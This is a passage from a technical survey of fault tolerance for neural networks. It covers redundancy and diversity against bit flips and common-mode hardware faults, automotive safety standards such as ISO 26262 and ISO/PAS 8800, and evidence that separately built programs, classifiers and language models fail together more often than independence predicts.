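3. It counts how many times in a row each network's answer differs from the group's. After more than four in a row, it leaves out that network's scores too.

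To test the system, Gao and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in the part of the configuration memory that controls the arithmetic circuits. They ran 4,000 test pictures for each flip that affected the computation. This would have taken more than three years on one board, so they used 20 boards for two months.

Gao and colleagues first tested the networks alone. About 31 percent of the flips changed the computation. Of these, 12 to 13 percent reduced a small ResNet to roughly the level of guessing, while 4.5 percent seriously damaged ResNet-110, which ran on a larger circuit. They conclude that the larger circuit is more reliable, but it has over three times as many configuration bits for radiation to hit. Multiplying the published figures gives about 14,000 bits in each block of the small circuit where a flip would seriously damage the network, and 16,000 in each block of the large one,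 so the large circuit is about as likely to suffer such a flip.

The groups of diverse networks kept their accuracy above 90 percent for almost every bit flip in one member. For 96 to 99.8 percent of the flips, depending on the group, accuracy stayed above the 92.67 percent of ResNet-110 with triple modular redundancy (TMR). When one network produced no output at all, the groups still scored above 93 percent. TMR would have lost no accuracy in any of these cases, but the groups did better because they started more than a percentage point ahead and usually lost less than that.

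The rule for spotting a faulty network may work less well in a car. The CIFAR-10 pictures are unrelated, so a healthy network rarely disagrees with the group five times in a row, but successive frames from a car's camera show almost the same scene. If one healthy network reads a difficult sign correctly and the other two misread it, the combiner could soon exclude the only network that is right. The rule also lets a faulty network influence the output for the first few pictures.

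A flip in any one of about 850 of the combiner's 27,385 configuration bits cut accuracy to below 40 percent, usually by making the combiner choose the first category for every picture. Because these faults also lowered the total score, Gao and colleagues built two combiners and, when their answers differed, used the one with the higher total score. Accuracy then stayed at 94 percent for every flip they tested in either combiner. The extra circuit is tiny compared with the networks. The networks are all on one chip, and these tests do not cover faults in the parts they share.

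### NAPER

Gao's combiner can exclude a damaged network but doesn't repair it. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to repair weights on small devices that must respond by a deadline. It averages the scores of two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, it stores a checksum for each network and the position-by-position sum of the two networks' weights.

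Suppose a weight is 0.5 in network A and −0.2 at the same position in network B, so the stored sum is 0.3. A flip then turns the 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. NAPER proceeds as follows:

1. **Detection.** It adds the weights of A and B and compares the result with the stored sum. They no longer match.
2. **Location.** It calculates a checksum for each network's layer by adding up all the weights in it. The checksum for A is wrong, so the fault is in A. If both checksums were right, the fault would be in the stored sum.
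3. **Continued operation.** B answers alone, so the system can still meet its deadline.
4. **Recovery.** When there is time to spare, NAPER subtracts B's weight from the stored sum and gets 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. If the stored sum is damaged, NAPER calculates it again from A and B.

With floating-point numbers, rounding may make the recovered weight differ slightly from the original. The difference is normally as harmless as a flip in one of the least significant bits.

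Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as cameras. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds, an unprotected ResNet classified nearly 75 percent of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, NAPER about 74 percent and TMR about 67 percent. NAPER was about 40 percent faster than TMR, with and without bit flips. It saved no memory, because two networks and their sum take up as much space as three networks, and the checksums add slightly more.

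NAPER leads TMR by seven points partly because it checks weights faster, which leaves time for larger networks, and partly because it averages two networks that make different mistakes. In a test with MobileNet, a compact image network, only one size of network fitted on the device, so the test isolates the effect of averaging. Averaging alone raised accuracy from 86.2 to 88.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1 to 64.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

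NAPER's fault detection and repair do not depend on the networks being diverse. NAPER is faster than TMR because it makes one comparison per weight instead of two. Every step would work just as well if A and B were identical. The system would then not need the stored sum, since it could compare the two copies directly, use the checksums to find the damaged one and copy the weights from the other. That would take two stored sets of weights instead of three. Diversity therefore requires NAPER to store an extra set of weights, but it improves accuracy.

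NAPER can repair any number of flips in a layer, but only if they all fall in one of the three stored sets (A, B or the sum). Different layers can have damage in different sets. This limit matters at the highest tested fault rate, one flip per 100,000 bits. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or 8.6 million bits, so it would have about 86 flips at that rate. If flips were equally common in both networks, the larger layers would almost certainly have damage in both, and NAPER could not repair them. The good results at this rate therefore depend on the damage staying within one set per layer. NAPER protects only stored weights, not intermediate values or circuits.

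Rajagede and colleagues included Gao's ensemble of ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-44 in their comparison. The ensemble was the fastest method but lost accuracy as bit flips accumulated. They treated it as having no fault detection, although Gao's combiner would have excluded a badly damaged network.

Another of their comparisons raises the question of whether a second network is necessary. A single network with checksums and a clean copy on disk needed less than 2 percent extra memory. It was as fast as NAPER in the MobileNet test without flips, but it missed some deadlines while it reloaded weights from the disk. For a device that can tolerate a short pause, this method deals with flipped weights using much less extra memory than a second network.

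### Protection without a second network

Modern graphics processors use error-correcting codes that store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, usually enough to correct one flip and detect two. Ko and colleagues cite a training run in which 16,384 such processors worked for 54 days and memory errors the code could not correct interrupted the work 72 times. That is one interruption per 34 years of processor time. Many small devices lack error-correcting memory, which is one reason Rajagede and colleagues chose a method that runs in software.

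RangeGuard, the method of Ko and colleagues, uses the same 16 check bits to protect only the information about which range each value belongs to, such as 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 or above 8. When a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the code shows that the value belonged between 0 and 2, and the memory returns a standard value for that range, which may be slightly wrong but cannot be enormous. In simulations, ResNet-50 kept nearly its full accuracy up to one flip per 10 million bits, about ten times the rate at which it failed without protection. For one language model, the improvement was about 10,000-fold. The method slowed a simulated processor by less than 0.01 percent on average, but it requires new circuits in the memory controller.

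*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) describes a method that uses an error-correcting code to correct a single flip in a weight and sets the weight to zero if it detects two. This adds 47.5 percent to the circuit area, compared with 200 percent for TMR. Raji and colleagues tested the method on a small network that reads MNIST digits. With one flip per 1,000 bits, accuracy was about 10 percent without protection, 66 percent with the code alone and 99 percent with the code and zeroing. With one flip per 100 bits, accuracy fell to 14 percent. It stayed at 99 percent only when they allowed no more than two flips in any weight, and real faults would not be limited in this way.

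**Limits on activations.** A system can cap each unit's output, called its activation, at the largest value seen in normal operation, which limits the harm a corrupted weight can do to later layers. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) compared several fixed functions that units apply to their weighted sums. Networks that used the common ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers unchanged, however large, failed first. Networks whose units could output only one of two values lasted longest.

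Bacellar and colleagues also compared number formats. Floating-point networks collapsed at about one flip per 100,000 bits, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about one flip per 1,000 bits. Networks made of small lookup tables instead of weights lost only about 2 points of accuracy when a tenth of their bits were flipped, because each flip changes a unit's output for just one pattern of inputs. These tests used small tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, and nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large image networks.

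Vinck and colleagues used fault-aware training, injecting bit flips during training so that the network learned to work despite them. If a 1 percent loss of accuracy was acceptable, a small digit network tolerated over 50 percent more flips than before, and a larger network for CIFAR-10 tolerated three times as many. The training did not reduce accuracy in the absence of flips. Flips in the 32-bit values made training unstable, so they assumed that the hardware protects those values.

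Pranto and colleagues instead trained networks to be less sensitive to weight changes in general. These networks had 20 to 50 percent fewer bits whose flip destroys at least 90 percent of their accuracy. Many such bits remain, so this training is better used alongside error correction than in place of it.

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a small supervising network that takes only the main network's scores as input and predicts whether a bit flip has caused a wrong answer. The added network has at most about 1 percent as many weights as the main network, which needs no retraining. In tests on five image networks, it detected 91 to 95 percent of the wrong answers caused by single bit flips, but also flagged 3 to 12 percent of right answers.

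False alarms would be a serious problem in use, because real flips are rare, whereas half the test examples were failures. The false alarm rate for ResNet-50 was 3.8 percent, so a healthy network reading ten pictures a second would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and trying again after an alarm, but a small device could hardly do that every three seconds.

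None of these methods produces an answer if the chip's control circuits stop. Gao and colleagues' group of networks kept working when one network stopped because the others had their own processing circuits. An identical copy could also have taken over, but with the accuracy of a single network. The methods can be combined with redundancy. For example, each network in a group can use 8-bit weights and limits on its activations, so that fewer bit flips cause wrong scores to reach the combiner.

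## Hardware faults that reach every copy

Redundancy protects against a bit flip only if the flip stays in one copy. Some hardware faults change the results of every copy in the same way, so comparing the results or taking a vote cannot reveal them. Engineers already guard against such faults in the small processors that control brakes and steering. Since 2019, researchers have tried to do the same for the larger chips that run neural networks.

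### Two identical wrong results

Suppose a car runs the same sign classifier twice in a row on the same chip for each picture and compares the answers. One of the chip's multipliers has a permanent defect that keeps the bit worth 64 in its output at 1. When the network multiplies a pixel of brightness 12 by a weight of 5, the multiplier returns 124 instead of 60. The second run sends the same two numbers through the same multiplier and gets 124 again. If this error makes the first run read a 30 sign as 80, the second run also reads 80, so the comparison does not detect the error. A third run would give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would not correct it.

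Running the copies on separate circuits deals with this defect but not with every common cause. A chip's supply voltage can dip briefly, and circuits that are too slow at the lower voltage then pass on wrong values. Two identical cores (processing units) executing the same instruction at that moment can make the same mistake. The copies may also read their weights or the camera picture from the same memory, and a bit that flips there before they read it affects both. Even separate chips of the same type share any design flaw.

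Faults that reach every copy can matter a great deal even if they are rare. Suppose a hardware fault corrupts a given copy on one trip in 100,000. If faults struck two copies independently, they would corrupt both on one trip in ten billion. If just 1 percent of faults hit both copies, they would corrupt both on about one trip in ten million, or 1,000 times as often. Two independent faults would also rarely produce the same wrong answer, so comparing the copies' outputs would usually catch them.

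### What ISO 26262 asks for

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers applying the standard rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure to the situation and controllability. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

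Level D permits a car's main chip fewer than 10 remaining hardware failures per billion hours, according to *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* by Jha, Cui and colleagues. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, a rate of 10 would mean one such failure every 100 days.

According to *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019), the standard explicitly calls for sufficiently independent redundancy at levels C and D, so that a single fault cannot make the redundant parts fail in the same way. If designers can prove this independence, they may combine cheaper parts to reach a higher level, with two level B parts reaching level D, and a level A part and a level B part reaching level C. The standard does not define how to measure diversity, so safety experts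 usually judge it case by case.

Many car systems can do without a level D computer because they have a safe state. *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a steering lock. If the lock fails, the system can release the steering wheel, so only the part that detects the failure has to meet level D. A self-driving car often has no safe state, because it must keep steering and braking and may have no driver to take over. The chip that detects objects therefore has to meet level D itself.

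### Lockstep processors

Ordinary car processors reach level D with dual-core lockstep. Two identical cores run the same program, and a comparison circuit checks every value they send to memory. In the Infineon AURIX and some ARM Cortex-R processors, one core runs slightly behind the other. If the delay is two cycles, a voltage dip that hits the first core at its 1,000th step hits the second at its 998th. Because the dip corrupts a different step in each core, the comparison circuit, which lines up matching steps, finds a mismatch. The processor can then reset.

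The two cores share one memory and the connections to it. Error-correcting codes and checksums protect these with much less overhead than a second copy would add. Lockstep still halves the useful work per core, but the manufacturer has to design and test only one type of core.

A delay does not help if the core's design is wrong, because both cores then make the same miscalculation two cycles apart. Designers must show separately that the remaining risk from design flaws is negligible. Some lockstep processors also arrange the circuits of their cores differently on the chip, so one physical cause is less likely to damage both in the same way.

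### Two runs on one graphics processor

Neural networks need far more computation than these processors can provide, so self-driving cars use graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units, which Nvidia groups into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. In 2019, GPUs met level B on their own. Reaching level D required either two GPUs, which doubled the hardware cost, or a second type of chip with its own software, which nearly doubled the cost of design and testing.

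Alcaide and colleagues looked for a way to get the necessary diversity from one ordinary GPU. In their software-only method, the car's lockstep processor sends the GPU two copies of the input, starts the same program twice, and compares the results. The two runs must use different GPU blocks, so that a permanent defect affects only one run, and must do the same calculation at different times, so that a voltage dip affects them differently.

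Whether this works depends on the size of the program. Two copies of a medium-sized program can run side by side, and usually take less than twice as long as a single run. A very short program finishes before its second copy starts, so both copies may use the same block. Alcaide and colleagues recommend running such programs on the lockstep processor. In one test this took seven times as long, which is acceptable for a task that lasts a few millionths of a second. A very large program fills the GPU, so its second copy has to wait. The developer has to rewrite it to use fewer units at once, and in two tests the rewritten pairs took about 2.5 times as long as the original pairs.

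The second run started 9 to 18 microseconds after the first because the processor launches programs one at a time. Alcaide and colleagues assume, without testing it, that this gap lasts until the runs finish. They also assume that a block never mixes programs from two separate queues. In their other 2019 paper, they describe a block switching between two programs and warn that both copies of a calculation may end up on the same block because Nvidia does not let developers control the assignment. The software-only method therefore makes diversity likely on such a GPU but cannot guarantee it.

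The other paper proposes changing the GPU's scheduler, the circuit that assigns work to blocks. Under a policy called HALF, each copy gets half of the blocks. Under SRRS, the copies run one after the other, and each starts on a different block, so that no calculation uses the same block twice. Alcaide and colleagues simulated both policies on 11 programs and compared them with duplicate runs under the normal scheduler. HALF added almost no running time for nine programs and at most 10 percent for the others. SRRS added up to 99 percent, because it prevents two medium-sized programs from running at the same time. These figures exclude the extra time needed to run everything twice.

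A fault in the scheduler might send both copies to the same block, which does no harm until that block also develops a defect. Alcaide and colleagues therefore require regular tests of the scheduler.

Neither paper includes fault-injection tests, so the evidence for detection is reasoning about where and when each calculation runs. The test programs were general GPU benchmarks, and the time overhead may be different for a large image network. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with stronger guarantees. It controls how the GPU distributes the work, so that matching parts of the two runs always use physically different units.

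Some newer chips have duplication built in. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network accelerator for use in space, with a redundancy mode that the system can switch on for critical work. The mode reduces throughput by 48 percent and energy efficiency by 53 percent.

### Alternate camera frames

Two runs can share a defective multiplier and still reveal the defect if they process different numbers. In the earlier example, a pixel of brightness 12 gave 124 instead of 60. If the same pixel has a brightness of 13 in the next camera frame, the correct product is 65. The bit worth 64 is already 1 in that number, so the multiplier returns the right result. The two products therefore differ by 59 instead of 5.

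DiverseAV, which Jha and colleagues presented in 2022, uses this effect. It runs two copies of a complete driving program on one processor and gives them alternate frames. Successive frames show nearly the same scene but differ in many bits. In real recordings at 10 frames a second, the centre of a typical object moved by 5 pixels between frames, while a typical pixel changed in 8 of its 24 bits.

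The copies' commands can differ slightly, because a car slows down or turns a little between frames. DiverseAV compares their commands for throttle, brake and steering, and raises an alarm if the average difference over several frames is too large. It sets the limits to the largest differences that occur in fault-free driving at each combination of speed and acceleration. After an alarm, a backup system has to bring the car to safety.

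The researchers injected 3,039 faults into GPU calculations during three dangerous situations in the CARLA simulator, such as a car ahead braking hard. Some faults corrupted a single instruction, and others corrupted every instruction of one type. Only 37 led to a collision or moved the car more than 2 metres off its normal path. The table compares DiverseAV with two alternatives. Precision is the share of alarms that came from runs with one of those outcomes, and recall is the share of those runs that set off an alarm.

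| System | Precision | Recall | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, compared with its own previous commands | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies with the same frames on separate processors | 0.18 | 0.84 | 2 | 2 |
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | 2 |

DiverseAV needed twice the memory of a single copy but hardly any more computation, because each copy processes only half of the frames. In 150 runs without faults, it raised no false alarms and the car stayed within 50 centimetres of its usual path. Its alarms typically came well over a second before a collision.

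Jha and colleagues put the chance of missing a dangerous fault at about 0.001, or 4 in 3,189 runs. This is low mainly because most faults were harmless. DiverseAV's recall was 0.87, so it missed about one in eight of the dangerous faults. Both 0.87 figures are the best among several settings, so a new test might give slightly lower results.

The low precision of the two copies on separate processors is less serious than it looks, because their unnecessary alarms were about real faults that did no harm during a short test. A permanent defect could still cause an accident later, and a driver might want to know about it.

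The tests covered one driving program, whose network reads three cameras and plots a path. Faults in the main processor caused only crashes and hangs, which the system detects without any comparison. Halving the frame rate is safe only if the car does not need every frame. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which a commercial system could drop from 30 frames a second to 10 in many situations.

### A cheaper second accelerator

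Rounding differently is another way to make two runs process different numbers. Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023), in *Efficient diverse redundant DNNs for autonomous driving*, pair a full accelerator with a second one that drops some of the bits. If the second accelerator ignored the last four bits of an 8-bit number, it would treat 183 as 176. Its circuits can be smaller, since a 4-bit multiplier takes roughly a quarter of the area of an 8-bit one. It runs as fast as the main accelerator and uses the same stream of data from memory, so it needs no second copy. The stream needs its own protection, because a flipped bit in it reaches both accelerators.

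The two accelerators report slightly different boxes and scores even when both are healthy, so the system needs a simple rule for which differences matter. With this rule, faults led to missed or false detections of only a few relatively small objects. Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection*, argue that a car can tolerate such mistakes because small objects are often far away or in the background, and because the software averages its confidence over successive frames, so an occasional miss has little effect. The argument is weaker for permanent defects, which can cause the same miss in frame after frame, and the small objects missed could include distant pedestrians.

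### Diverse execution and diverse learning

All of these methods run one trained network twice. They vary where or when the chip does the calculation, or which numbers it uses, but both runs apply the same learned rule and make the same mistakes. Alternate frames and rounded weights change the calculation a little more and may occasionally change the answer for a borderline picture, but Jha and colleagues explicitly exclude the network's own mistakes from what DiverseAV is meant to detect.

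Separately trained networks can help with both problems because they may have learned different rules and they multiply different numbers, even on the same chip. If the second network's weight is 7 instead of 5, the defective multiplier correctly returns 84 for the pixel of brightness 12, because 84 already includes the bit worth 64. One defect will therefore usually affect the two networks differently. But a fault that sets every score to zero could make both networks return the first category on the list.

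| Arrangement | Permanent defect in one arithmetic unit | Voltage dip | Mistake the network has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network twice in the same unit | missed | detected | missed |
| Two cores in exact step | detected | may be missed | missed |
| Two cores with a delay | detected | detected | missed |
| Alternate frames on one processor | usually detected | usually detected | mostly missed |
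| Separately trained networks on one processor | usually detected | usually detected | detected if only one network makes it |

Comparing the outputs of different networks is less precise than comparing identical copies, because different networks also disagree on hard pictures when nothing is broken. Restarting the chip does not resolve those disagreements.

In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue for combining both kinds of protection. In their view, deep learning conflicts with current safety standards because it is partly random and depends on its training data. ISO 26262, for instance, calls for testing each piece of software against a written specification, which a neural network lacks. The paper uses examples to show how redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with the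 standards.

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), a later paper from the same research centre in Barcelona, turns this into a method. It proposes running a network two or three times on slightly altered inputs, for example with a little random noise added, and comparing what the outputs mean instead of their exact bits. Two runs agree if both find the same pedestrian, even with slightly different scores. This comparison is meant to catch both hardware faults and model errors, and BSC's *Safexplain* software has the same aim. The noise changes many of the numbers in the calculation, which should help expose a defective circuit. It may help much less with learned mistakes, since random noise corrected few of the CNN's failures in Machida's digit test.

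Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), vary what the networks learn. They train the first classifier on all the German traffic signs. A separate gatekeeper network estimates whether that classifier will read each picture correctly. Pictures that fail this check go to another classifier, trained only on such pictures, and then to a third classifier. If no gatekeeper's confidence is high enough, the system gives no answer.

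| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three networks with refusal | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three networks without refusal | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Wrong answers fell mostly because the system refused to answer for some pictures. According to the published counts, the first network would have misread 2,596 of the 3,533 refused pictures and read the other 937 correctly. There were many mistakes to catch because the networks were far less accurate than others tested on these signs, some of which exceed 98 percent.

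This design would do little against hardware faults, although its networks are diverse. The first network handles 58 percent of the pictures alone. The gatekeeper assesses each picture before the first network processes it and never checks the output, so a flipped bit in the first network could change the output unnoticed. Diverse networks protect against hardware faults only if at least two of them process the same picture and the system compares their outputs.

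### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 deals with faults and does not mention deep neural networks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which include wrong answers from a network that has no broken part.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds to ISO 26262 without replacing it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies both to a network that estimates a battery's charge, describes ISO 26262 as covering systematic and random hardware faults in all the car's electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the AI system and its models. Two staggered runs of one network can therefore help to satisfy ISO 26262, but the designer needs other evidence that the network's answers are good enough.

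ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation against the weaknesses of neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). That paper describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance available but finds that no current standard fully covers those weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report for industry in general, also lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its control measures. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

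## Do diverse networks fail independently?

Early researchers in N-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Researchers have since run similar tests on image classifiers, language models and programs written by AI. In nearly all of these tests, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but how much more often varied widely.

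### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

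Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of a well-tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure counts that there would be about 127 such inputs if the programs failed independently. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of the 1,255 inputs, three on 343, and four or more on 361, including two inputs on which eight failed.

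In some pairs, one program failed on every input that made the other fail. For example, one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so the expected number of shared failures for this pair would be 0.3 if the programs failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared fault did not always produce many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times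 as a result, but this fault made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

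Knight and Leveson's critics cited a different result from their own experiment. Six teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a flight control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment did not test independence, because it counted identical faults rather than joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs had often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

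Critics also questioned the quality of the programs, calling the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as programmers do.

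The critics also thought a six-page specification was too short to allow much diversity, and contrasted it with the 64-page one used in Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson thought the longer document allowed less diversity because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of the programs failed. He argued that a system gives a wrong output only if the programs' wrong results match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system built to keep working has failed if it produces no result. The right definition depends on whether the system can safely do without an answer.

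The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but other research supports its main point. A NASA team that included Kelly tested 20 programs from four universities on about 920,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because students wrote all these programs, and Knight and Leveson's were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

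### Hatton's argument for dependent versions

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that developers should ask whether three ordinary versions are more reliable than one excellent version that costs as much, and not give up on several versions merely because they fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using Knight and Leveson's data. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 37 on average, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been about 640-fold, so dependence removed most of the theoretical benefit but left a substantial one.

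The worst program produced about half of all the failures, and without it the improvement falls to 11-fold.

Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the versions became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues simulated better development by removing the worst programs one by one. The improvement first shrank to 7-fold and then grew, reaching more than 40-fold in most of the later steps. The NASA data, from programs tested under six combinations of simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite trend. When the average program failed on 0.64 percent of inputs, voting improved reliability 64-fold, but when it failed on 0.004 percent, the improvement was only twofold. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that dependence can rise or fall as reliability improves, and that nobody can predict which will happen.

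### Overlap among image classifiers

Machida found far more joint failures than independence would predict for three kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. Wen and colleagues, in a 2025 study that combined voting with rejuvenation, measured how much the failures of AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet overlapped on 12,630 German traffic signs. For each pair of networks, they divided the number of shared failures by the less accurate network's total failures. This ratio averaged 0.444, about nine times the 0.05 expected if the networks failed independently, which is the average failure rate of the more accurate network in each pair. The highest possible average was 0.65, which would have required the less accurate network in each pair to fail on every sign that the other failed on.

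The same pattern appears in a much larger set of networks. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 classifiers for ImageNet photographs. They suspected that researchers could reuse one test set for years without getting misleading results because the classifiers were so similar. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent.

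The average classifier was right on 75.6 percent of the pictures. Together these figures imply that an average pair both misread about 17 percent of them, about three times as often as independence predicts. When one classifier misread a picture, another also misread it about 70 percent of the time. Mania and colleagues found high similarity on CIFAR-10 too, among networks produced by automated searches that varied the settings or the architecture.

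In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the correlation between the two networks' failures, which would be 0 if the networks failed independently.

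| Training data | Architecture | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Separate halves | Same | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Separate halves | Different | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation somewhat, while using a different architecture made no difference. But the two architectures differed by only one layer, so the table does not show that architecture is unimportant in general. The networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, by about 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10.

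Gottschalk and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss whenever one network gave a high score to the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined scores from 93.5 to almost 94.5 percent. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91 to about 72 percent.

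Giving the networks different inputs produced a lower correlation without any penalty. Five networks that each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of 0.24. At least one of the five was right on 97 percent of the digits, but each alone was right on only 70 to 82 percent. Awkward viewing angles may therefore have lowered the correlation partly by causing additional failures, which is a poor way to obtain diversity.

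### Which differences reduce shared failures most

The most informative comparison of training methods keeps accuracy nearly constant. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 ImageNet models and compared most of them with a single ResNet-50, using only models with 74 to 78 percent accuracy for the main results. They measured the share of pictures on which exactly one of the two was right. This share rose in the following order:

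1. new random starting weights
2. different training settings, such as the learning rate
3. a different architecture
4. a different training objective
5. a different collection of training data

The training objective is the task a network is trained to do. Most ImageNet classifiers learn to reproduce labels. SimCLR learns to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture, while CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures with their captions. CLIP and ALIGN also learned from much larger datasets, gathered separately from ImageNet.

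Combining models also helped more when their training differed more. ResNet-50 was right 76.5 percent of the time and ALIGN 75.5 percent, but their combined scores were right 83.4 percent of the time. One reason is that each model tended to be more confident on the pictures that only it got right, so averaging the scores often favoured the right answer. A version of CLIP did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on plants and animals. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such division by subject.

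Some of the five steps are better separated than others. A new architecture often requires new settings, and the models with the least overlap usually differed from ResNet-50 in both objective and data. Only two models differed from it in objective alone, compared with 51 in settings, so the objective may explain part of the last step's size. The order of the steps still agrees with the smaller studies by Sharkey and Sharkey and by Chen and colleagues, in which separate data helped most.

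### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Companies train language models separately, but on much the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models using results from HELM, a public collection of benchmark tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, so using models from different companies avoids little of the overlap. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the comparison included every question that at least one of the two got wrong.

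Some questions have one wrong option that attracts almost everyone. Manrique and colleagues attribute the matching wrong answers in their legal test to shared misconceptions, often about such an option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by measuring how often all the other models' wrong answers match on the same question.

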